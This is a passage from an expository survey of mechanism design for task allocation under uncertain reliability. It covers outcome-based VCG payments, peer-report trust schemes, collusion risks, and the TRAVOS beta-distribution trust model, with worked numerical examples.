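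Their example is a delivery worth 20 to the centre. A package can travel over a single direct link, which succeeds with probability 0.1, or over two links in sequence, each of which succeeds with probability 0.5. Every attempt costs 1. Agent 1 owns the direct link and the first link of the longer route, and agent 2 owns the last link.

The direct link has an expected welfare of 0.1 × 20 − 1 = 1. The longer route succeeds a quarter of the time, and the second attempt takes place only half the time, so its expected welfare is 0.25 × 20 − 1 − 0.5 = 3.5. The centre chooses the longer route. (Porter and colleagues print 0.2 instead of 0.1 in their calculation for the direct link, but their result of 1 requires 0.1.)

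If the package arrives, everyone except agent 2 gains 20 − 1 = 19, compared with the 1 they could expect without it, so agent 2 receives 18. If the package is lost on either link, the others lose 1, so agent 2 must pay 2. Its possible results are:

| Result | Probability | Payment to agent 2 | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both links succeed | 0.25 | 18 | 17 |
| Only the first link succeeds | 0.25 | −2 | −3 |
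| The first link fails | 0.5 | −2 | −2 |

Agent 2 expects to gain 2.5. Yet half the time it pays a fine for a delivery it never had the chance to attempt.

Now suppose agent 1's first link never works, but agent 1 reports a probability of 0.5. An honest agent 2 would always lose 2, so agent 1's lie gives agent 2 a reason to lie as well. If agent 2 reports that its own link never works, the centre chooses the direct link and agent 2 breaks even.

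Agent 1 has no financial reason to start this. If the first link were useless, agent 1 would expect to gain 1 by reporting honestly, because the centre would then use the direct link, and to lose 1 by lying. But an honest mistake about its own link would hurt agent 2 just as much as a lie, so agent 2 needs to trust agent 1's judgement as well as its honesty.

The centre also does badly. When the agents report honestly, it expects to pay 4.5 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2, a total of 7.5, for a delivery with an expected value of only 5.

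Deliberate failure is also harder to rule out with this scheme. The 2002 paper stated that all its results hold even when agents can fail on purpose. The 2008 version makes an exception for this scheme, because an agent that fails at an early task may avoid the cost of a later one.

### When the centre can check costs

Both drawbacks shrink if the centre can learn each agent's actual costs after the work. It can then reimburse those costs and pay each agent a small fixed share of the total welfare achieved. This leaves each agent with a net gain equal to its share of welfare, so if the others are honest, it gains most by helping the centre find the best allocation.

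In the delivery example, total welfare is 18 if the package arrives, −2 if the second link fails and −1 if the first does. With a 10% share, agent 2 would gain 1.8 in the best case and lose 0.2 in the worst, instead of gaining 17 or losing 3. Total expected welfare is 3.5, so the two agents would expect 0.35 each and the centre 2.8. Smaller shares would leave the centre with nearly all of the expected welfare.

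However, the incentive to be honest shrinks with the share. At 1%, agent 2 would expect to earn 0.035 in total, and a small bribe or the trouble of working out its own reliability could outweigh that. The remedy also requires the centre to tell real costs from padded ones, which is easier for computing time than for a contractor's effort.

### Who can bear the risk?

These results all assume that agents are risk-neutral. Under the single-job contract, agent 3 gains 40 nine times in ten and loses 170 the rest of the time. Suppose it has savings of 200 and cares equally about every doubling of its money (logarithmic utility, a standard model of caution). It would then value the contract about as much as a sure loss of 5, so it would prefer to understate its ability and let agent 2 have the job. That would reduce expected welfare from 129 to 110.

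Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, prove that if a scheme is truthful for risk-neutral agents, insurance can make it truthful for risk-averse ones too, without changing the allocation. The centre acts as the insurer and guarantees each agent its expected gain, so it must be able to calculate the odds. It can do this when, for example, the only uncertainty comes from its own random draws.

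Here only the agent knows the odds. If the centre insured agents based on their reports, agent 1 could claim certainty and receive a guaranteed 210 − 129 = 81. That would give it a profit of 51, whereas the uninsured contract gave it an expected loss of 54. Full insurance removes the link between pay and results, and brings back the second-price formula that failed at the start. A truthful scheme must leave some risk with the agent who knows the odds. Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, prove that the general form of the scheme requires risk neutrality.

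### Can the centre do without fines?

Some agents can't pay a fine. A small firm may go bankrupt, and a program may have no money of its own. The centre could offset the fines by giving every agent a fixed sum that doesn't depend on its own report. It would have to give this sum to the losers too, since a bonus for winning would again reward exaggeration. In the three-agent example, the sums would be 129, 129 and 110, and the centre would expect to pay 447 in total for a job worth 210. Porter and colleagues reject this kind of remedy because the payments would be unacceptably high.

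Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, study what a centre can achieve if it pays only for success and never imposes fines. An agent will work for a success payment only if the payment is at least the agent's cost divided by its probability of success. The agent's incentives depend only on this ratio, which is 60 for agent 1, 100 for agent 2 and about 67 for agent 3. Agent 1 has the lowest ratio even though it is the least valuable of the three.

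That makes full efficiency impossible. Suppose agent 2 faces one rival, who may have either agent 3's abilities or agent 1's. The efficient choice is to hire the rival if it has agent 3's abilities, and agent 2 otherwise. To make the work worthwhile for a rival like agent 3, the centre must promise at least 67 for success. But a rival like agent 1 would expect a profit of about 3 from the same promise, so it would claim to have agent 3's abilities. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, the same lie would cost it 35 on average, because of the fine.

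Bollini and colleagues ask instead how a centre can make the most profit without fining contractors, when it knows how likely each combination of cost and reliability is. For a single job, they find an optimal scheme that a computer can calculate quickly and that can make telling the truth a dominant strategy. With *N* agents and *K* possible combinations for each, the centre earns at least 1/(*NK*) of what it would earn if it knew everyone's abilities, and in the worst case it can't do much better without fines.

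Where agents can pay, their willingness to risk a fine can indicate how reliable they are. In *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias*, Ma, Meir and colleagues (2019) assign reservations that people often fail to use, such as places in exercise classes, according to how large a no-show penalty each person will accept. *Contract Design for Energy Demand Response* (2017) applies penalties to electricity customers who promise to cut their consumption when demand surges. Customers bid for these contracts, and a high bid tends to indicate low reliability, because a customer who expects to pay fines needs more compensation.

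### Agents that misjudge themselves

Suppose agent 1 sincerely believes that its probability of success is 0.9. It appears to offer a welfare of 159, so it wins the job. It expects to gain 30, but its true expected result is a loss of 54. Expected welfare drops from 129 to 75, while the centre benefits, collecting 129 instead of 110. The scheme gives agents a strong reason to learn their own reliability, but until they do, it tends to select those who overestimate it.

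Agents that underestimate their chances of success take on too few jobs. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six language models to predict their success on software tasks, then used the predictions to calculate bids in simulated auctions with a penalty for failure. GPT-5.2 predicted a 63% chance of success on average but succeeded 81% of the time. Its bids were so cautious that it won only about 5% of the auctions. It earned less than a cent per task, compared with the 39 cents it would have earned if it had known which tasks it could solve.

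Porter and colleagues' scheme cannot correct such errors because, as Ramchurn and colleagues point out, it uses only each agent's own opinion of its reliability.

### Uncertain agents and no money

*Mechanism design with uncertain inputs* (Feige and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies agents who are unsure about their own jobs in a setting without payments. Several players each want to run one job on a shared machine before a common deadline. The scheduler asks how long each job will take and tries to finish as many jobs as possible.

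If players know exactly how long their jobs will take, the scheduler can run the shortest jobs first and stop each one when its reported time is up. A player who reports too short a time gets cut off, and one who reports too long a time may have to wait longer, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Honesty stops being dominant when players are uncertain about the lengths. Players with short jobs add a safety margin, while players with long jobs, who wouldn't get a turn if they were honest, report short times and hope to finish before they're cut off. The scheduler may end up running long jobs first, cutting them off and finishing nothing.

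Feige and Tennenholtz prove that no scheduler can prevent large losses of this kind, even if each job has only two possible lengths, one at most twice the other, and its owner knows the exact probabilities. They divide the jobs into groups. Jobs in each group typically take twice as long as those in the group before, and each group has many more members. Each job also has a small chance of being as short as those in the previous group. If the scheduler gives one group a useful amount of time, owners in the next group gain by posing as its members, unless the scheduler gives them comparable chances. The same applies to each successive group, until there isn't enough time for everyone. With about *n* jobs, an informed scheduler could finish roughly 2^(√(log₂ *n*) − 1) of them, while a scheduler that depends on the players' reports finishes no more than about three on average.

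Uncertainty or self-interest alone would be harmless here. The players know their own odds as well as Porter and colleagues' agents do, but the scheduler has no fines or rewards to deter false claims.

Feige and Tennenholtz therefore propose a more modest goal. A player's fair share is roughly its chance of finishing if everyone else's job were like its own. Their scheduler guarantees each player at least half of this, whatever the others report, and makes honesty a dominant strategy. The basic idea is to give everyone the same amount of time on average and let each player take it as a lottery. Suppose ten players share 100 hours, and one has a job that takes 10 hours with probability 0.2 and 20 hours otherwise. Taking 10 hours for certain would give it a 20% chance of finishing. A 50% chance of getting 20 hours raises this to 50%, which is its fair share, so the scheduler guarantees it at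 least 25%. Reporting a shorter job would only get it a worse lottery.

Feige and Tennenholtz also consider players who have a single best guess about their job's length and no probabilities. They say the scheduler should treat these players' overestimates and underestimates alike and keep the penalty for both small, which they call forgiveness. Suppose a job takes 9 hours, and the scheduler has 4 hours available per remaining player. A player who reports 9 hours runs with probability 4/9, or about 44%, and finishes. One who reports 10 runs with probability 40% and also finishes. One who reports 8 runs with probability 50%, and if the job is unfinished after 8 hours, it gets another hour with probability 80%, so its chance of finishing is also 40%. An error of one hour in either direction therefore lowers the chance of finishing by about four percentage points. By contrast, in Porter and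 colleagues' example, agent 3 pays 110 when it fails, even though it correctly reported that it would fail one time in ten.

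## Asking agents to rate one another

The payment scheme for self-reported reliability gives a contractor good reason to report what it believes, but an honest report can still mislead. Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of a film company that hires outside firms to render images. One firm keeps reporting a high probability of success because it thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, but the company has counted several of its jobs as failures. If the firm meets its own standard nine times in ten and the company's five times in ten, its honest report of 0.9 misleads the company as much as the same report would from a firm that knew the company's figure was 0.5.

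The company can also ask the firm's other customers, and give the most weight to those whose standards are close to its own. Dash, Ramchurn and Jennings (2004), in *Trust-Based Mechanism Design*, used this idea in a payment scheme that bases trust in an agent on the successes that all the other agents report. Over many rounds, the scheme came to always choose the most successful and cheapest agents, and it chose better than comparable models when reports were biased. But its payments didn't depend on whether the work succeeded. Ramchurn and colleagues, including Dash and Jennings, later wrote that agents had strong incentives to exaggerate their chances of success. Their 2009 scheme ties payments to results.

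### Turning ratings into trust

In the 2009 scheme, each agent reports its cost and a peer-report vector, which is a list of its estimates of every agent's probability of success, including its own. The centre combines these ratings into a trust value for each agent, usually by taking a weighted average:

*tⱼ = w₁r₁ⱼ + w₂r₂ⱼ + … + wₙrₙⱼ*

Here *tⱼ* is the trust in agent *j*, *rᵢⱼ* is agent *i*'s rating of agent *j*, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The centre then chooses the allocation with the highest expected welfare, using trust as the probability of success.

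Ramchurn and colleagues use an example with one job, worth 1 to the centre, and two agents who could attempt it at no cost. The centre gives their ratings equal weight:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's rating of | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Agent 2's rating of | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Trust in | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The efficient choice is agent 2, with an expected welfare of 0.8. If the centre had asked the agents only about themselves, both would have reported 0.6, and the centre would have had no reason to prefer either.

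### Why the loser needs paying too

Under the scheme for self-reports, only the winner has money at stake. It receives the value of the job if it succeeds, minus the best expected welfare available without the winner. A natural extension to peer reports ignores the ratings the winner gave when calculating the amount to subtract.

This gives agent 1 a reason to lie. If it is honest, agent 2 wins and agent 1 gets nothing. If it rates agent 2 at 0, trust in agent 2 falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins the job with a trust of 0.7. Without agent 1's ratings, the only estimate of agent 2 is its own, 0.6. Agent 1 therefore expects to gain 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 from the lie, while expected welfare drops from 0.8 to 0.7.

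Unlike the losing bidder in an ordinary auction, the loser here has contributed the valuable information that agent 2 is the better choice. If the rule pays nothing for this information, the losing agent would earn more by hiding it and taking the job.

Ramchurn and colleagues solve the problem by paying every agent according to the result. If the job succeeds, the winner receives the job's value, *V*, minus a deduction, *B*. Each loser receives *V* minus the winner's reported cost, minus a deduction of its own. If the job fails, the payments leave out *V*, so they are usually fines. The deduction can differ from agent to agent, but an agent's reports never affect its own deduction.

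Suppose agent 1's deduction is 0.6, the amount the failed rule subtracted. If agent 1 is honest, agent 2 does the job and agent 1 expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If agent 1 lies and takes the job, it still expects only 0.1.

In the general proof, an agent that wins expects *V* times the trust in itself, minus its cost and its deduction. An agent that loses expects *V* times the trust in the winner, minus the winner's reported cost and its own deduction. In both cases it expects the total welfare from the job minus an amount it can't influence, so honesty is its best strategy for the same reason as in the earlier schemes.

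In a second example, the ratings can only be 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and everyone's deduction is 0.6. Each of the two agents receives 0.4 if the job succeeds and pays 0.6 if it fails, whichever of them did the work. Since trust is at least 0.6, neither expects to lose. If trust in the winner is 0.6, the centre expects to pay the agents nothing in total and keep 0.6. If trust is 0.8, it expects to pay them a total of 0.4 and keep 0.4. The centre earns less from more reliable agents because any increase in reliability raises the total payment by twice as much as it raises the job's expected value.

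Losers take on a risk they can't control. In this example, an agent that did no work pays 0.6 whenever the other one fails. The scheme needs agents willing to stake money on their opinions of one another.

### What an agent has to believe about the others

The proof by Ramchurn and colleagues depends on the assumption that each agent judges the chance of success by applying the centre's trust formula to its own true ratings and the ratings that the others report. An agent therefore treats the others' reports as honest when it calculates its prospects. Under this assumption, they call truthful reporting a dominant strategy. They consider the assumption natural where the raters' past dealings are public, as on eBay or Amazon.

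An agent that knows another's report is false may do better by lying in response. Suppose agent 2 reports its own reliability as 0 instead of 0.6, and agent 1 knows this. Trust in agent 2 drops to 0.5, so if agent 1 is honest, the centre gives agent 1 the job. But agent 1's pay depends on what actually happens, and agent 2's real chance of success is 0.8, compared with 0.7 for agent 1. Agent 1 therefore does better if agent 2 gets the job. It can bring this about by rating itself at 0.1, which lowers the trust in agent 1 to 0.45, below agent 2's 0.5.

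Ramchurn and colleagues acknowledge that honesty is only an ex-post equilibrium without the assumption. It is a dominant strategy in the single-job scheme for self-reports.

### How large the deduction should be

If the deduction is zero, no honest agent expects to lose by taking part, but the centre pays each agent the whole welfare from the job. A larger deduction saves the centre money but may lead some agents not to take part.

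Suppose that in the second example agents may also give a rating of 0.3. To make sure that even the most pessimistic agents take part, the centre has to lower the deduction to 0.3. If trust in the winner then turns out to be 0.8, the centre expects to pay a total of 1 for a job with an expected value of 0.8. It could instead keep the deduction at 0.6 and accept that the most pessimistic agents will stay out. An agent that rates everybody at 0.3 and expects the other to rate everybody at 0.8 puts trust at 0.55, so it expects to lose 0.05. If it stays out, the centre sees only the ratings of 0.8, so a high deduction can exclude the warnings that the centre most needs.

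Ramchurn and colleagues also give a formula for a deduction that keeps everyone willing to take part but costs less than a deduction of zero. Each agent's deduction is the best welfare available if that agent does no work, assuming it has given whatever ratings make this figure lowest. In the first example, agent 1 could rate agent 2 at 0, which would lower trust in agent 2 to 0.3, so agent 1's deduction is 0.3. Agent 2's is also 0.3, because its lowest possible rating would leave trust in agent 1 at half of agent 1's own 0.6. Each agent then expects 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the centre again expects to pay 1 for a job with an expected value of 0.8.

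Good information is expensive under this formula because each rater's pay grows with the difference its ratings could have made. Suppose a job is worth 1, only one contractor can do it, and ten past customers each rate the contractor at 0.9. If the centre weights the ten ratings equally, each customer's deduction is 0.81 and each expects 0.09. Together they expect 0.9, which is the job's entire average value, before the centre has paid the contractor. If the centre knew that no honest rating could be below 0.6, the customers would expect only 0.3 in total.

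The scheme also covers the case where agents request tasks from one another. In an example with *n* agents, each wants one task done, which is worth 1 to it, and attempts are free. With ten agents, all ratings at 0.9 and a lowest possible rating of 0.5, the payments total 3.6 on average, and the tasks have a total expected value of 9. The agents who requested the tasks receive that value, and the centre only pays. Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that the centre always profits in this example, which holds for a parent company that counts its business units' gains as its own. They describe the film company this way at this stage, but an independent marketplace would lose 3.6 on average.

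They suggest that some centres might accept a low profit in return for full participation. For example, a government that commissions public works may want construction firms to survive. A company about to make a film that could bring in many future contracts may want every available opinion before it picks an editor.

### The cost of finding the best allocation

The centre can allocate a single job by comparing the candidates, but with many tasks and many requesters it has to search through combinations. In an ordinary auction, a requester doesn't care who does the work, so each request has one value. When reliability matters, the same request has a different expected value for every possible team. If 20 requesters each want the same five kinds of task, and any of 15 agents could do each one, there are 20 × 15⁵, or about 15 million, ways to meet a request.

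Ramchurn and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. They translated it into a form that commercial optimisation software can handle, and tested it on computers of the time. The software solved cases with fewer than 200,000 possible allocations within 40 seconds. It took less than a minute for 50 agents and 6 tasks, and hours for 70 agents and 8 tasks. The number of tasks affects the running time most. With 20 requesters and 15 performers, it rose from 34 seconds for 5 tasks to 40 minutes for 8 and three days for 10.

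These times are for finding one allocation. To work out the payments, the centre has to solve a similar problem again for each agent, with that agent removed and its ratings set to their worst values. Agents do best by reporting honestly because the centre picks the best allocation for the reports it receives. A faster, approximate search sometimes misses that allocation, which can give agents a reason to adjust their reports. The centre can safely shorten the search by restricting the options before it sees any reports. If it decides, for example, that no car may take more than two passengers, and then finds the best allocation within that limit, the proof still holds.

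### When agents care about one another's work

*Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings, 2016) examines how far outcome-based payment can be extended. In the model, an agent may value any feature of an allocation, including who works with whom, and may gain or lose from tasks it has no part in.

Their basic example is a package delivery worth 1 to carrier 2. Carrier 2 can deliver the package alone, succeeding with probability 0.5, or carrier 1 can take it halfway and carrier 2 can finish the trip. Carrier 2 never fails on the second half, but carrier 1 always fails on the first, so carrier 2 should make the delivery alone.

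Carrier 1 gains by lying under the ordinary Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule. If it claims any probability above 0.5, the centre chooses the joint delivery. If it claims certainty, it appears to raise carrier 2's expected value from 0.5 to 1, so carrier 1 receives 0.5 and then loses the package. Under outcome-based payment, the centre compares the zero value carrier 2 actually got with the 0.5 it could have expected without carrier 1. Carrier 1 therefore has to pay 0.5, whereas an honest report would have cost it nothing.

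Zhao and colleagues prove that outcome-based payment makes honesty an ex-post equilibrium in every case if and only if the agents' valuations are multilinear in the probabilities of success. Let *v*(*p*) be an agent's valuation of an allocation when some agent succeeds with probability *p* and all the other probabilities stay fixed. The condition is:

*v(p) = p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0)*

An agent's valuation must be linear in each agent's probability of success separately, which means that agents must be risk-neutral about everyone's performance. A product of probabilities meets this condition. For example, Carrier 2 values the joint delivery at *p*₁ × *p*₂, which rises in a straight line with either probability if the other stays fixed.

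The valuation *p*₁² × *p*₂, in which carrier 2 dislikes depending on an unreliable partner, violates the condition. Suppose carrier 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, carrier 2 never fails on the second half, and carrier 2 alone would succeed with probability 0.7. Carrier 2 values the joint delivery at 0.8² = 0.64 and its own at 0.7, so it should work alone. If carrier 1 claims a probability of 0.9, the joint delivery appears to be worth 0.81 and the centre chooses it. Carrier 1 then receives 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if it succeeds and pays 0.7 if it fails, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10. Carrier 1 gains by lying because the payments value the joint delivery at 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, an average of 0.8, while carrier 2 values it at only 0.64.

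Preferences like this are common. In the 2015 version of their work, Zhao and colleagues mention a traveller who books a taxi to catch a flight and wants no risk, and people who attempt open research questions even though they will probably fail.

The 2016 paper applies the scheme to ridesharing. Bob and Tom are each driving to the same party, and Alice plans to take a taxi for 20. A detour to pick her up would cost Bob 3 and Tom 2. Both men enjoy Alice's company, but Bob doesn't want her to travel with Tom, because they might discuss a business idea Bob shares with her. Suppose her company is worth 1 to whoever drives her, and her riding with Tom would bother Bob as much as losing 4. If everyone is sure to attend, the best plan is for Bob to drive Alice, for a welfare of 20 − 3 + 1 = 18. If Tom drove her, welfare would be 20 − 2 + 1 − 4 = 15.

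Without Bob, Tom and Alice would be better off by 19, and with Bob driving, Alice saves 20. Bob therefore receives 1 if he attends and would have to pay 19 if he didn't. His detour costs him 3 and Alice's company is worth 1 to him, so he loses 1 even with the payment, and the scheme isn't individually rational here. Zhao and colleagues show that it is individually rational exactly when agents who have no task never suffer from what the others do. Bob would still rather take part, because if he stayed out, Tom would drive Alice and Bob would be worse off by 4.

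Peer reports can change the plan. Bob says he is certain to attend, but suppose Tom and Alice each put his chance at 0.7. The average of the three opinions is 0.8, which lowers the expected welfare from Bob's offer to 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. That is less than 15, so Tom should drive Alice.

### Does the trust formula matter?

Ramchurn and colleagues state that their scheme works with any trust formula, but Zhao and colleagues state that honesty requires a formula that is multilinear in the individual ratings. A weighted average and the product of all the ratings are both multilinear, but the square of the average is not. Agent 1 in the first example has ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared average is 0.49. If the rating of 0.6 is replaced by a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 0, a multilinear formula would keep the same expected value, but the expected squared average rises to 0.6 × 0.81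 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.55.

The papers seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about what the payments depend on. In Ramchurn and colleagues' scheme, payments depend on whether the task succeeds, and trust is defined as the probability of success. The proof uses the trust value and doesn't depend on how the centre calculated it. With the squared average, trust in the two agents would be 0.49 and 0.64. Agent 1 would expect 0.64 minus its deduction if it were honest and 0.49 minus the same deduction if it lied to get the job, so honesty would still be best.

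Zhao and colleagues only sketch their proof, which inserts the trust formula into the agents' valuations and applies the earlier theorem to the result. That theorem concerns probabilities that become 1 or 0 once the outcome is known. An agent's probability of success does this, but no later event turns one customer's rating of 0.6 into a 1 or a 0. The restriction to multilinear formulas makes sense for a payment rule that treats each rating as a separate event. If the centre pays only according to whether the task succeeded, the broader claim by Ramchurn and colleagues appears to be right. The difference matters in practice because many statistical trust models give less weight to ratings that look suspicious, so the weights depend on the ratings and the formula is no longer multilinear.

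Both papers assume that agents accept the formula as the true probability of success. Suppose agent 1 rates itself at 0.9 and agent 2 at 0.6, while agent 2 rates agent 1 at 0.5 and itself at 0.9. With equal weights, trust is 0.7 in agent 1 and 0.75 in agent 2. If agent 1 has far more experience and considers agent 2's ratings worthless, it believes that it would succeed 90% of the time and agent 2 only 60%. It can get the job by lowering its rating of agent 2 to 0.4, and it expects to gain by doing so. If its view is correct, the lie also improves the allocation. When the centre uses the wrong weights, well-informed agents therefore have a reason to misreport their ratings to correct for them.

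### Why the results have to be visible

Economists call valuations interdependent when one party's value depends on what another party knows. Peer reports create this situation, since the value the centre expects from agent 2 depends on agent 1's experience with it. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that efficient schemes rarely exist in such cases when agents have several independent pieces of private information. This holds even if honesty only has to be each agent's best choice on average, given correct beliefs about what the others are likely to know and assuming the others are honest.

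The working paper behind that article, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), covers a case that closely resembles peer reports. An agent has information that affects someone else's value but not its own, and the efficient choice depends on that information. No scheme can then be both efficient and incentive compatible, because the information does not change what the agent wants. Agent 1 prefers the same report whether it thinks well or badly of agent 2, so at best the centre can make it indifferent between a good report and a bad one.

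If agent 1's cost is private too, the centre can't even make agent 1 indifferent about how it rates agent 2. Suppose the job pays 1, and a bad rating of agent 2 raises agent 1's chance of getting it from 0.3 to 0.7. The bad rating is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to agent 1 if its cost is 0.1, and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 if its cost is 0.3. The centre would have to charge exactly this amount for a bad rating, but it doesn't know the cost. If it based the charge on the reported cost, agent 1 would have a reason to misreport its cost instead.

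Outcome-based payment avoids the problem by giving agent 1 a stake in agent 2's success. If agent 1 earns 0.4 when agent 2 succeeds and loses 0.6 when agent 2 fails, its opinion of agent 2 affects what it wants. Jehiel and Moldovanu's scheme bases payments only on the agents' reports, not on outcomes. Zhao and colleagues work out that, in the simple case of independent tasks, such a scheme could be efficient only if the private value of an agent's success were proportional to its social value. If an agent's success were worth twice as much to the agent itself in one allocation as in another, it would have to be worth exactly twice as much to everyone together.

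Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, found a general way to make efficiency possible again. The centre settles the payments only after it has carried out the allocation and the agents have observed what they gained from it. Mezzetti's scheme has two rounds of reports, but Ramchurn and colleagues, who include Mezzetti, need only one because everybody can see whether a task succeeded.

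Jehiel and Moldovanu also assume that the agents' private information is independent, and they suspect that efficient schemes may exist when it isn't. Customers of the same contractor usually have similar experiences, and other researchers have used this similarity to reward honesty without waiting for a result. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the peer prediction method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, which pays a rater according to how well its report fits the reports of others. Honesty is only one of the method's equilibria, and some agents may expect to lose by taking part. The rewards also don't depend on what is at stake, so feedback on a car mechanic is rewarded in the same way as feedback on a bridge builder.

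### Who decides whether the job succeeded?

The scheme exists because agents disagree about what counts as success, but its payments depend on a single verdict. If the centre is also the customer, it has a strong incentive to give a false one. In the second example, a successful job is worth 1 to the centre, which pays the two agents 0.8 in total and keeps 0.2. If it declares the job a failure, it keeps the finished work, still worth 1, and collects 1.2 in fines, for a total of 2.2. This incentive grows with the number of agents, because the verdict changes each agent's payment by the full value of the job.

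Ramchurn and colleagues reply that customers want good contractors to be available next time, and that a large undeserved fine could bankrupt one. That argument is weak for a customer with only one job to offer or many contractors to choose from.

The incentives are better when the customer and the centre are separate, as in the version with many requesters. The centre pays each requester according to the results of everyone else's tasks, not its own. A requester therefore gains nothing by reporting a success as a failure, but it also gains nothing by telling the truth, so a small bribe or a grudge could determine what it reports. A neutral inspector, or a test that both sides accept in advance, would be safer. Raters would then have to estimate each agent's chance of passing the inspection or test, whatever they think of its work.

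### Collusion and repeated dealings

The proofs show that no agent can gain by lying on its own, but agents that coordinate their reports can do much better. Suppose the two agents in the first example agree to report their own reliability as 0 and to rate each other honestly. Trust is then 0.4 in agent 1 and 0.5 in agent 2, so agent 2 still gets the job and succeeds with probability 0.8. But under Ramchurn and colleagues' formula, each agent's deduction depends on the other's rating of itself, so both deductions fall from 0.3 to 0. Each agent now expects 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the centre expects to pay 1.6 for a job with an expected value of 0.8. Neither agent has a reason to break the agreement, because its own reports don't affect its deduction and the job already goes to the right agent.

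A fixed deduction would prevent this trick but allow another. Losers receive the value of the job minus the winner's reported cost. Suppose the winner's cost is 0.2 and it reports 0. It would have won anyway, so it loses nothing, and each loser receives 0.2 more. The losers can share this gain with the winner.

Ramchurn and colleagues mention that agents that meet repeatedly can also offer low prices in early rounds to corner the market, or accept early losses to spread damaging information about competitors. They suggest that the designer either limit agents to strategies that respond only to the current round, or let them learn about one another before the centre allocates any tasks and then run the scheme once. The centre also has to find out how much weight each agent's ratings deserve. Ramchurn and colleagues expect that agents may have to learn these weights over many interactions,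 and that they could lose a lot while they experiment.

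## Learning a partner's reliability from past work: the TRAVOS model

An agent can learn how much weight another's ratings deserve by comparing what it heard about a partner with how the partner then performed.

Stephen Marsh's 1994 doctoral thesis was one of the first attempts to define trust in a way a program could calculate. Marsh gave trust a value between −1 and 1. An agent in the model cooperates when its trust in a partner exceeds a threshold, which rises with the risk and falls with the partner's apparent competence. Yu and Singh point out that the calculation uses only the agent's own experience.

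Castelfranchi and Falcone later distinguished between believing that a partner is able to do a task and believing that it is willing to do it. A success record shows only how often the partner was both. Suppose one contractor can do 95% of its jobs but attempts only 80% of those, while another attempts every job and can do 76%. Both succeed 76% of the time. A larger reward could raise the first contractor's success rate to 95%, but it would not raise the second's.

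*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) describes a trust model for software agents that form temporary partnerships, for example to share computing resources. It defines trust as the probability that a partner will do what it agreed to, so a single number covers both ability and willingness. The model assumes that past jobs involved obligations similar to those of the next one, and the paper recommends assessing each kind of obligation separately.

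### The beta estimate

Suppose a customer knows nothing about an agent's probability of success, *b*, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The agent then succeeds *m* times and fails *n* times. For any *b*, the chance of that exact sequence of results is *b*ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ. Since all values started equally likely, the customer's belief in each value is now proportional to this expression. The resulting curve is a beta distribution with parameters *α* = *m* + 1 and *β* = *n* + 1.

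The customer's estimate is the average of this distribution. To find it, multiply each value of *b* by its weight, add up the results and divide by the total weight. The integral of *b*ᵐ(1 − *b*)ⁿ from 0 to 1 is *m*! *n*! / (*m* + *n* + 1)!, and with one more factor of *b* it is (*m* + 1)! *n*! / (*m* + *n* + 2)!. Dividing the second by the first gives:

*estimate = (m + 1) / (m + n + 2)*

After 8 successes and 2 failures, the estimate is 9/12 = 0.75. After 80 successes and 20 failures, it is 81/102 = 0.79 and much less uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of 0.12.

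The formula works as if every agent began with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent with no record gets an estimate of 0.5. That is too low in a market where most agents succeed nine times in ten. Teacy and colleagues note that a customer may start from other prior information. The choice matters most when the customer has seen few results.

Jøsang and Ismail used this estimate in their 2002 beta reputation system, a central service for online communities. Users rate one another's performance, and the service converts each rating into amounts of positive and negative feedback, which replace *m* and *n*. The original system had no defence against false ratings. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska later added a filter that ignores ratings far from the average. The filter works only if most raters are accurate.

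### When to ask others

TRAVOS first calculates the beta estimate from the customer's own record of the agent. It then calculates a confidence value, which is the probability that the agent's true probability of success lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, the confidence is 0.2 when the customer has no record, 0.58 after 8 successes and 2 failures, and about 0.99 after 80 successes and 20 failures.

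If confidence is below a set minimum, the customer asks other agents for their records. Otherwise, it relies on its own experience. Teacy and colleagues reason that a customer with plenty of experience has little to gain from more opinions, which take time to collect and may be misleading.

This rule depends on how certain the estimate is, but not on whether a better estimate would change the decision. In the earlier example of two data centres, the cheap one was the better choice for a £20 job only if its probability of success was above 75%. A record of 8 successes and 2 failures puts the estimate at that threshold, so other opinions could be very useful. TRAVOS would treat a record of 2 successes and 8 failures the same way because it gives the same confidence of 0.58, even though the chance that the true probability is above 75% is then only about one in 8,000.

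The simplest way to combine the reports is to add up everyone's successes and failures, including the customer's own. *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005), an earlier paper on the model, gives an example with three witnesses. One has seen 12 successes and 9 failures, another 1 and 4, and the last 3 and 4. The total of 16 successes and 17 failures gives an estimate of 0.49, with a confidence of nearly 0.8.

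The combined estimate is as good as if the customer had seen all the jobs itself, provided that the witnesses are honest and share the customer's standards, and that the agent treats them and the customer alike. The last condition fails if the agent puts more resources into work for a valued customer.

Adding up reports also lets a witness gain influence by exaggerating how many jobs it has seen. Suppose honest reports on about 820 jobs give an estimate of 0.66. A witness that reports about 200 successes and 200 failures lowers the estimate to 0.61. If it instead claims about 5,000 of each, the estimate drops to 0.51.

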